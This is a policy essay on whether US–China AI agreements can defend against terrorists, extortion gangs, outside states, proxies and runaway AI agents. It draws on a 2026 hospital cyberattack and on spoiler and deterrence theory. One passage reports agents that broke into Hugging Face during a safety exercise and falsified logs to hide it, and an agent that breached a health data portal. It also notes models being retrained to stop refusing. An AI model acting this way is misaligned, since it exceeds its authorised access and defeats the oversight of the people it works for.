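# Whether agreements between great powers can protect against non-state and destabilising actors who use AI

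## The arrangements, the actors and the four things a defence must do

A great-power arrangement is any standing understanding between major states, binding or not, to talk, notify one another, compare assessments or restrain themselves. The United States and China are building one for artificial intelligence. Their presidents agreed in September 2026 on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an arrangement relies on both governments wanting to avoid a crisis. Terrorists, criminal gangs, other states and hackers whom states hire or tolerate are not party to it, and some of them stand to gain from a crisis.

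A cyberattack on a hospital makes the question concrete. On the morning of Monday 26 October 2026, the University of New Mexico's Health Sciences Center discovered intruders in its network. About forty minutes later it asked healthcare staff to shut down and unplug their computers, and by mid-afternoon it was diverting ambulances and had cancelled all clinic appointments for the day, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). The health system runs the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, so for part of that day New Mexico had no emergency department able to treat the most severe injuries, according to an Associated Press report published by NDTV as *US Hospital Network Closes Clinics, Diverts Ambulances After Cyberattack*. An extortion group called BYOD claimed the attack and said it had compromised 36,000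 machines, a figure that has not been independently confirmed.

The accounts of the attack mention a synthetic voice that played on hospital computers, but no use of AI in the break-in. A similar attack that did use AI is easy to imagine, because hackers already use it to scan networks for weaknesses in minutes and to write more convincing phishing emails, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Qilin ransomware racks up 168 healthcare victims*. Security firms have also described extortion attacks in which a person picked the victim or set the goals and an AI model did much of the rest, including one in ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* and another in Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026).

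Suppose that an AI agent had carried out the break-in. (An agent is a program in which a model carries out a chain of actions, such as running code and logging in to machines, with little supervision.) Suppose too that its operators lived in a third country and routed their traffic through rented servers in China. Officials in Washington would see an attack on a trauma centre coming from Chinese addresses. They would first want to know whether Beijing was behind it, and soon afterwards where the operators got such a capable model, who could arrest them, and where to send that night's ambulances. A line to Beijing would help much more with some of these questions than with others.

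### What the governments would tell each other

An incident channel is a hotline through which one government tells another about a dangerous AI event or asks about one. Companies run most of the systems, so a government would often have to learn of an incident from a company before it could tell the other government. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy. His example was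 a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system had launched by accident.

The report therefore goes from company to government to government, and somebody decides at each step whether to pass it on. In the imagined New Mexico case, the victim's country starts the exchange by asking for information, and the country with the servers answers if it has investigated and is willing to share what it found. If the attackers ran a model on their own machines, no AI company would have anything to report. Triolo added that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. That is plausible, since a rival could learn from a frank notice what went wrong inside a leading laboratory.

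In a joint risk assessment, two governments compare or combine their tests and judgements of what AI systems could do. They share this information before an incident occurs. It might cover whether a model can break into a hospital network unaided, or how much it helps a beginner grow a pathogen. Governments can cooperate more or less closely on these assessments. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. That would show each side how the other tests its models. Sharing the results would be a larger step, and running the tests together would be larger still.

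Participants at a workshop run by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab proposed deeper measures, including shared evaluations and collaborative red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults (*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The trouble is that testing what a terrorist could do with a model also more or less shows what an army could do with it.

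A transparency measure is information that a state gives about its systems, doctrine or tests so that others do not misread it. It needs no reply and often has no particular addressee. The workshop's proposals include system cards, the documents in which a developer describes what a model can do and how the developer tested it. Companies write these cards, so a government that wants credit for them must require them or vouch for them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a plan for national policy on advanced AI, suggests transparency into data centres and clearly communicated escalation ladders, in which a state sets out in advance how it would respond to each level of provocation. In the hospital case, a standing Chinese declaration that its services leave hospitals alone would give Washington something to weigh against the server addresses, though its value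 would depend on Beijing's record of keeping to it.

All three instruments are confidence-building measures, a term from the Cold War that the workshop's proceedings define as "measures that address, prevent, or resolve uncertainties among states." BYOD is therefore relevant only as something two states might be mistaken about.

### Four kinds of actor

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the threats that AI poses to national security into rival states, rogue actors and AI systems that escape human control. These categories are a little coarse for judging an arrangement between governments, because a state can be a party to the arrangement, an outsider, or a sponsor of people who act on its behalf.

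Non-state actors, from terrorist cells to criminal gangs, act without any government's authority, and it matters whether they want money or harm. The security firm Cyble counted 168 confirmed healthcare victims of Qilin, a ransomware group based in Russia, through June, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so a gang that lives by it needs hospitals to survive and has little to gain from attracting military attention. Greig (2026) reports in *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* that BYOD, whatever its reasons, even posted several apologies for the New Mexico attack. A cell that wants deaths has no such financial reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues chiefly have this kind of cell in mind when they warn that capable AI could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons and break into critical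 infrastructure.

A spoiler is a state or non-state actor that expects to gain if an agreement fails or a crisis breaks out. Neither the gang nor the cell need be one. An extortionist with no views on relations between Washington and Beijing can still start a crisis between them by attacking a hospital in one country through servers in the other.

A state outside the arrangement is a more likely spoiler. It neither receives notifications nor owes them, and if it has a quarrel with one of the two powers, it may profit when they come into conflict. Such states already have AI tools. Digital Trends' *A hacker turned a popular AI tool into a cybercrime machine* recounts Anthropic's report that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to get remote jobs at large American technology companies by fraud. Job fraud is far from provoking a war, but a government that can organise it can put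 the same tools to other uses. Unlike a gang, a state also has a capital and an economy that others can threaten.

Proxies are harder to classify. A proxy is a group that a party to the arrangement directs, or tolerates as long as its victims live abroad. Proxies appeal to such a party because it can keep to the text of an agreement while the group does what the text forbids. If the other side asks about the group's actions, the party can answer, perhaps truthfully, that no government agency was involved.

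Knowing which country attackers work from also doesn't establish whether they act for its government. A safe haven is a country whose government cannot or will not stop attackers working from its territory, and outsiders find it hard to tell inability from unwillingness. Qilin is based in Russia, but Moscow might direct the group, tolerate it or have failed to catch it. Russia is not a party to the US–China arrangement, so even if Moscow directed Qilin, the group would be an outside state's instrument for the purposes of that arrangement. An investigator therefore has to establish both who carried out an attack and on whose behalf, and the evidence for the second is usually weaker.

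The last group is AI agents that act outside their instructions, with no hostile person behind them. VOA cites two cases from 2026: nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Such an agent has no stake in whether two governments get along, so one might reasonably question whether it belongs in a list of actors who threaten an agreement.

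It belongs there because when a hospital's records vanish, the screens look the same whether a gang, a foreign service or a runaway experiment is responsible. The government has to start making decisions before anyone knows which it was. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided the incidents that a channel might handle into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. The division is sound, but somebody has to make it under pressure, using logs that the agent itself may have altered.

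Once AI agents are known to cause harm by accident, the sponsor of a deliberate attack can call it a malfunction, and a government that reports a real malfunction may not be believed. The remedies for accidents also differ from those for deliberate attacks. The threat of prison can deter an agent's developer but not the agent itself. The developer's government can be influenced too, because it has good reason to report an accident quickly if it might otherwise be mistaken for the attacker.

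### Clarify, deny, deter or punish, absorb

Against all of these actors a defence has four jobs, and an arrangement between great powers is worth what it adds to them.

Clarifying means stopping rivals from misreading an event. The danger is catalytic escalation, in which a third party's act sets off a conflict between two powers. Before it retaliates, a government needs attribution, a finding of who carried out the attack, with a stated level of confidence. Bessent described this task when he said that the US–China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An arrangement achieves this if it gives the government under attack information it can believe, in time. A truthful denial of responsibility doesn't help if it comes after the counter-attack or if nobody believes it.

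Denial keeps the means of attack out of an actor's hands. (Strategists also use the word for defences so strong that an attack looks pointless, but those belong under resilience.) Hendrycks and colleagues describe three methods, citing controls on fissile material and chemical precursors as precedent. States track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors. Developers guard the inner workings of their best models against theft. AI companies also build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as firms that synthesise DNA refuse orders for known pathogens. A joint risk assessment could help by showing both governments which models need such guarding, provided they act on it at home.

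How much any of these levers can do depends on how a developer releases its model. A model's abilities reside in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests and receive answers, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anthropic had this control when it found a hacker using its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, a case that Digital Trends also describes.

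An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers and small firms value this because they can study and adapt the model without asking permission. An attacker can also run it on his own machines, retrain it until it stops refusing requests, and keep it whatever the developer later decides, because the developer has no account to close and cannot recall copies. Hardware is still an obstacle, since the largest models need many chips. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in much the same position as someone who downloaded an open one.

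Deterrence means making an actor expect to lose more than it gains from an attack, and punishment means imposing that loss afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from reckless bids for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage data centres. They do not rely on deterrence against terrorists and propose denial instead.

Gangs have no data centres worth bombing, so punishing them means finding people and locking them up. LB.ua's *В Україні викрили міжнародне хакерське угруповання яке отримало понад 40 млн доларів* (2026) describes an operation by Ukraine's Office of the Prosecutor General and the FBI that shows how much work this takes. The suspected network posed as IT support staff and used AI to automate its calls, and at least 28 companies paid it more than 40.5 million dollars in total. Investigators counted at least 27 members in the organisation and over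 60 participants in the wider network, spread across eight jurisdictions. Four key suspects are in custody and face up to 15 years in prison. What happens to the rest depends a good deal on where they live and what the government there will do. An incident channel might carry a request for server records or an arrest, if both governments were willing to use it that way.

Absorbing an attack means limiting the damage once it has begun. This depends on resilience, the ability of the intended victims to withstand an attack and recover from it. Warnings from abroad can help if they arrive in time to fix the vulnerability, but most of the work is local. In Albuquerque two other health systems, Presbyterian and Lovelace, took in extra patients without needing to know who BYOD was, and the university's hospitals were open again by the end of the same day. Greig reports that on the Wednesday the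 Health Sciences Center said all its facilities were fully functional and that it had paid no ransom.

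## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have held official talks on AI since 2024. The statements they have issued each contain a few sentences on AI, mostly about the two governments themselves. Non-state actors came up in May 2026, when an American minister spoke of a "protocol" on AI, but the two governments did not mention them in September, when they wrote down what they had agreed.

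### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, supported by the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing treated the meeting as one pillar of the wider relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. On that reading, Beijing could get what it wanted from the meeting itself, but Washington also needed someone to behave differently afterwards.

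The two governments made no specific commitments in Geneva and issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. Although the talks covered misuse, neither side named any culprit except the other government.

Biden and Xi Jinping went further in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It is still the two countries' clearest statement on AI, because it identifies a single decision and specifies who must make it. It has no means of verification and does not address third parties. Nor does it apply to terrorist groups, which have no nuclear weapons to launch.

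### The protocol of May 2026

Speaking on the sidelines of Donald Trump's Beijing summit on 14 May, Bessent said that the United States and China would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The protocol's reported aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Bessent thought the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead".

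This was a demanding proposal for denial. Companies do most of the guarding and screening in both countries, so a meaningful protocol would have required each government to make its own companies do something they might not otherwise do.

But diplomats use "protocol" to mean either a binding supplement to a treaty or an agreed way of doing things, and Bessent used the word in a television interview. The two sides discussed an official dialogue in Beijing but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with a vague promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

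On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He talked about developing AI, governing it better and making it serve human civilisation. The published summary of his remarks does not mention a protocol or who might misuse a model. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described both countries as worried about terrorists and criminal gangs. This is plausible, since either country could be a victim, but it is the newspaper's account, and Guo did not commit his government to anything on the issue.

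In July officials were planning talks for September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Paul Triolo expected the negotiators to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. The May proposal depended on that definition, because two governments can hardly keep dangerous models away from anyone until they agree which models are dangerous.

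The US government acted at home without waiting for a definition. The Washington Examiner reported that the administration had recently pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. This was also a blunt form of denial, and it required no protocol with Beijing.

### The September texts

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who handles economic talks with Washington, in New York. Afterwards he told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. Twelve days before the meeting, according to The Straits Times, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models and said the Chinese government probably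 knew, an accusation Beijing called groundless.

Xi then came to Washington, and each government published its own list of results, neither of which is a signed agreement. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) the next day.

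The American and Chinese statements nearly match on AI. According to the American statement, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces, the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange to occur by November. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI is short for "super intelligence", which the Trump administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence".) The seventh of China's eight points has the same content, but it uses "AI" instead of "SI" and puts the next exchange in November rather than by November.

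These commitments are light. Officials can meet a commitment to exchange views simply by talking. Agreeing to establish a channel implies that it does not exist yet, and neither text obliges anyone to use it once it does. Five days earlier, Bessent had proposed a notification system, which usually means that each side is expected to report certain events, whereas a channel only makes reporting possible. The difference may result from bargaining or just from loose drafting, but in either case a government that did not report a serious incident would not have broken a promise.

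The United States and China use different terms for the technology, which could affect which incidents their agreement covers. According to the White House, the two countries agreed to say "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but went on writing "AI". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far better than people at nearly everything. Under that definition, a gang that used an ordinary model to break into a hospital's systems would not have caused an SI incident. The US administration clearly means AI in general, but The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026) reports that the fact sheet applies the new term to "applicable technologies", and someone still has to decide which technologies those are.

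Neither AI passage mentions non-state actors. The wording could be read to include them, because "risks" is broad enough to cover a terrorist with a capable model and an extortion attack is certainly an incident. The two governments can therefore discuss the subject, but neither has promised to raise it. The protocol announced in May was meant to stop certain people from obtaining a model, and that aim no longer appears at all. An incident channel doesn't serve it, because the channel is useful only after those people have obtained a model and used it.

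The AI point in Xinhua's list doesn't mention private criminals or outside states, though other points do. The point just before it, on drugs, credits the two countries' counter-narcotics and law enforcement agencies with jointly solving multiple cases involving new psychoactive substances and precursor chemicals, and with catching dozens of suspects in both countries. In the third point, the presidents agree that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. The drafters may have left such actors out of the AI point on purpose. Given how thin its wording is, I think it more likely that they had nothing to include, since the police had cases to report and the AI dialogue had barely begun.

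During the White House talks, Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent misuse and abuse of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He also said that they should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, so he may have had American restrictions in mind as much as criminals. The point the two countries agreed on did not include his remark about misuse.

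The September passages on AI do not set a threshold for using the hotline or name an office or person to contact. An official in Washington who consulted them on 26 October, as the hospitals in Albuquerque unplugged their computers, would have learnt that a channel was planned but not whom to call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Sensible advice has come from outside government. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that designated contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. In October Triolo was still suggesting to VOA what technical staff the channel would probably need and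 where they might sit. Melanie Sisson added that an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

In a separate military item at the end of the Chinese list, the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In an emergency, this military channel could matter more than the AI channel, because officers would be drawing up the options for retaliation. Neither government has explained how the two channels would work together.

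### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Treasury released the prepared text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), but the speech does not bind China. Bessent only expected an exchange of testing practices, and the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report of the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

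In the reported AI passages of the speech, Bessent discussed shared risks and misunderstandings between the two governments, but did not mention keeping models from anyone else. He had moved from what this report calls "denial" in May to what it calls "clarifying" in November. He also said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries. That is awkward for a hotline, which has to work even when the two presidents are not getting on.

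Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this understanding. China's account describes only a proposal by Xi, which does not single out military decisions. He told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

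The Shenzhen understanding is much broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but has a much weaker basis. Even its scope is uncertain. In one interview, Bessent referred variously to any military decisions, major military actions, and launching a major military operation. A drone that chose its own target in a battle already under way would violate the first version but might well comply with the third. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. Meanwhile, the American armed forces are expanding in autonomous warfare. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

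This understanding does not cover third parties either, but it could help against them indirectly. If an outsider staged an attack to set the two powers against each other, a human who had to approve the response would have a chance to doubt the evidence, whereas an automated system might act on it at once. That chance depends on how much time and information the human has.

The exchange promised for November took place if the promise referred to the Trump–Xi meeting itself, where the presidents discussed AI. The Korea Times read the promise this way, and Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The reports of the summit by Reuters, Bloomberg and VOA do not describe a session of officials with an agenda, and it has not been established whether one was held.

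The only public results were spoken statements. Trump announced that he and Xi would implement some "joint guardrails", Frudd reports, and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He was open to reasonable rules as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. In these remarks, Trump did not specify what American or Chinese companies must now do.

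In the CNBC interview in November, Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is too strong, since the data thief who used Claude and the agents that penetrated Hugging Face both relied on American models. His remarks also show how policy had shifted since May, from treating the misuse of models as a reason to make an arrangement with China to treating it as a reason to stay ahead of China.

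That same week the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips and remote computing power. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was running the dialogue and drafting the restrictions at the same time. Governments do this routinely, but it gives his Chinese counterparts reason to wonder how he will use what they tell him.

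### How much the talks should attempt

Some analysts favour limited talks. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want officials to exchange technical practices without negotiating. In the VOA report, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University similarly says the realistic goal is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. This approach is attractive because it requires no verification. Better tests might also show each government which of its models would be most useful to a terrorist, and each would decide for itself how to respond.

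Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, favours parallel action, in which each country makes its own systems safer without waiting for a treaty. This approach suits efforts to deny attackers access to AI, since most of that work is domestic. But if only one country's companies screen their users carefully, attackers will use the other country's models, and the screening will protect the first country less than intended.

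Triolo's position comes closest to restoring the aim of May. He wants crisis management with red lines, or agreed limits that neither side may cross, including limits on use by non-state actors. But a government can only make promises about its own conduct, so it cannot promise that no gang will use AI to attack hospitals. For a red line on non-state use to have any effect, the two governments would have to accept duties of their own, such as investigating an attack from their territory or handing over server records by a deadline. The September texts contain no such duties, and this seems to me the gap most worth filling.

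Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider safety agreements that carry some constraints, but he doubts that the two countries are ready for much. On a panel reported by VOA, he said that the modest results of September may already be close to the most they can agree on, because China trails the United States but is near enough to believe that it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind.

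Others suspect that talks could do harm. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless. If they are right, a Chinese official who shares test results is helping a rival hold China back. American sceptics can argue in turn that sharing methods helps China catch up. Both arguments are reasons not to exchange sensitive tests, but they are much weaker objections to a hotline that one government can use to tell the other that it did not attack a hospital.

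One danger of a hotline is that nobody answers. The Straits Times notes that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. If a call about an AI incident went unanswered, the silence might look like guilt even if the official receiving it only lacked the authority to speak. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told the newspaper that he doubts the two sides will use the mechanism effectively. The newspaper also notes that the mechanism does not include the private sector.

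How much distrust matters depends on what the two sides are trying to do. Sun thinks an alert system can work before they trust each other, because they need only recognise that both are vulnerable. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects substantive progress only after trust is established. Sun's argument is stronger for clarifying, because a government wrongly suspected of an attack wants to be believed and so has a strong reason to supply evidence. Chen's caution applies more to denial, where each government would have to believe that the other was really restraining its companies for months at a time, without a crisis to keep them focused on the problem.

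Either job needs officials with the authority to do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-through, the leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process". A commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security institute, criticises China for not yet publicly setting out a clear agenda for the dialogue and for leaving the United States to shape much of what the two sides will discuss.

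Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they want to return to the aim from May, they could model a new statement on their own statement on drugs, which identifies the agencies that worked together, the kind of offence and the arrests that followed.

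## Theory: why a bargain between two rivals does not bind a third party

Suppose that Trump and Xi agree in Miami to hand over server records after an AI attack. No court could make either government comply. Each would comply because it wants the same help when attackers hit its own hospitals, and because it expects the other to stop helping if it refuses. Most agreements between rivals depend on this kind of reciprocity. It can work without trust or goodwill, but it only constrains parties that lose something when the cooperation ends.

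### What each side has to lose

The table below illustrates the logic with invented scores. Each year, two states choose whether to keep or break a bargain. Keeping it might mean guarding their best models and answering each other's questions honestly. The spoiler is not a party to the bargain, and its column shows what it gains from the states' choices.

| | State A | State B | Spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|
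| Both keep the bargain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both break it | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A state that cheats while the other cooperates scores 4 instead of 3 that year. If the other state then stops cooperating too, both score 1 instead of 3 every year after that. Cheating benefits only a government that values next year's points at less than a third of this year's. Two governments that loathe each other can therefore keep a bargain for a long time, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

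The bargain's only penalty is that it ends. That lowers either state's score from 3 to 1 but raises the spoiler's from 0 to 4. If a hostile outsider attacks a hospital in Albuquerque through Chinese servers and Washington suspends the talks, the outsider has got what it wanted and has a reason to provoke another crisis. An extortion gang with no interest in diplomacy would have the same score in all four rows, so suspending the talks wouldn't hurt it either.

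A penalty meant to enforce a peace agreement can help those who reject it, as happened in Rwanda's civil war. Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, studied leaders and factions who use violence to wreck a peace that they think threatens their power, worldview or interests. In August 1993 Rwanda's president, Juvenal Habyarimana, signed a peace agreement with a rebel army and then stalled on carrying it out. The United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless he complied. Stedman found that the threat put pressure on Habyarimana but also emboldened Hutu extremists who had rejected the agreement and stood to gain if the peacekeepers left. In 1994 the extremists launched a genocide that killed more than 800,000 people in less than three months.

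### Which spoilers can be bought off

The extremists and the president needed different handling because they wanted different things. Stedman distinguishes three types of spoiler, mainly by their aims.

A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as redress for a grievance, a share of power or safety for its followers. It may fight hard for this, but the other parties can win its cooperation if they find its demands acceptable. Stedman's example is RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique with a fearsome reputation. RENAMO stalled and threatened to return to war, and the UN met some costly demands. RENAMO eventually accepted defeat in an election and disarmed.

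A greedy spoiler expands its aims when the likely losses and risks are low and reduces them when they are high, so concessions alone make it ask for more. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi's movement UNITA lost an election in 1992 and went back to war, and outsiders responded by offering it a continued role in negotiations. About 300,000 people died. Stedman recommends a long effort to hold such a group to agreed rules, with rewards for keeping them and penalties for breaking them. Threats are more likely to deter a greedy spoiler than any other type.

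A total spoiler wants total power and will not change its mind. Concessions strengthen it, and it treats threats as bluffs. The other parties can only defeat or marginalise it. To marginalise it, they can use what Stedman calls the "departing-train" strategy, making clear that the peace process will go ahead whether or not the spoiler joins. Cambodia, for example, held its election without the Khmer Rouge, who had signed the peace accords and then refused to demobilise.

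These types carry over fairly well to AI, although Stedman's spoilers all use violence against a peace agreement. A state that resents its exclusion from the US–China arrangement might be a limited spoiler, and a promise to warn it of dangerous incidents might satisfy it. An extortion gang isn't trying to undermine an agreement, but like a greedy spoiler, it wants more when victims pay and police leave it alone. A cell that wants mass death for its own sake comes closest to a total spoiler.

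Washington and Beijing could also use the departing-train strategy by agreeing in advance never to suspend their incident channel because of an attack by an outsider. In the table, the spoiler would then get 0 whatever it did. This is probably the most useful purely bilateral promise against spoilers, and the two governments would give up almost nothing by making it. But it removes only one motive for an attack, and a cell that wants to kill people could still achieve that by attacking.

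Applying the types during a crisis would be much harder. Stedman refined them by studying five cases from four peace processes of the 1990s, and he called his findings provisional. Even with peacekeepers in the country and a known leader to study, analysts disagreed about whether Habyarimana was an extremist or a pragmatist constrained by extremists. After an anonymous attack by an AI agent, officials might have no leader to study. Stedman also found that spoilers failed when outside custodians, usually the UN, had a coherent strategy for managing them. The United States and China have no custodian above them, so they would have to manage spoilers while watching each other.

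Agreements can themselves create spoilers. Stedman points out that a spoiler exists only once there is a peace process to undermine. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a summary of later research, counts governments among the potential spoilers and warns that imposed or badly conceived settlements can encourage them. Two great powers that decided between themselves which other countries may have advanced AI would risk encouraging spoilers in the same way.

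### Intent and capability

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach a similar division through different reasoning. In their plan, states threaten each other with sabotage to influence intent, since a government may decide not to bid for dominance in AI even though it could. Hendrycks and colleagues consider rogue actors less predictable and want to limit their capability instead.

They also argue that the threats between states depend on keeping the technology away from everyone else. A graded set of warnings has little value if an extremist faction that ignores the warnings has acquired a large stock of chips. AI may also make attacks harder to trace, and an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear from any threat.

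The case for treating terrorists differently rests on what a threat needs to work. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, describe deterrence as a kind of bargain. The state threatens to make the other side worse off if it attacks and offers it something better if it refrains. To deter by punishment, the state must be able to harm something the adversary values more than the attack, and the adversary must believe both the threat and the promise to hold back. There must also be some outcome that both sides prefer to fighting. If their preferences are exactly opposed, no such outcome exists and deterrence is impossible.

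Trager and Zagorcheva reject three reasons sceptics give for thinking that terrorists fail these tests: that they are irrational, that they are willing to die, and that they cannot be located for retaliation. Terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose means that serve them, and their supporters are often less committed than the attackers. A major attack takes long preparation, which gives a state many chances to frighten off someone whose help the attackers need.

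A state can also put a group's political aims at risk. In the southern Philippines, the American and Philippine governments accommodated some aims of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement, and made clear that they could take the concessions back if the Front worked with al-Qaida. Trager and Zagorcheva think this threat might even have persuaded the Front to inform on al-Qaida's people. They contrast this approach with using force against several groups at once, which gives those groups a common interest.

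For AI attacks, this means that it is worth deterring supporters even if nobody can deter the attacker. A cell might need someone to sell it a stolen account, rent it servers or launder its money. Those people run businesses and are probably unwilling to die for a cause. Members of extortion gangs are even easier to threaten, at least in principle, because they have money to lose and homes where they can be arrested. The arrests that followed the Ukrainian and American investigation described earlier depended on both facts. Deterrence works on many non-state actors, so it would be a mistake to treat all of them as beyond its reach.

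### Making states answer for groups

States can be held responsible for the groups they help. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) apply this to the fear that a hostile government might secretly give a nuclear bomb to a terrorist group and escape blame. That would make sense only if the government could stay anonymous, and they think it could not. Investigators attributed 97% of the attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A government that gave terrorists a bomb would therefore face much the same retaliation as one that launched it.

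The evidence behind those attributions has mostly come from phone intercepts, informants, tips from allies and routine investigation, according to the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief by the same two scholars. This is encouraging for AI cases too, because an AI agent that can falsify a server's logs still can't easily stop one of its operators from telling a friend what they did.

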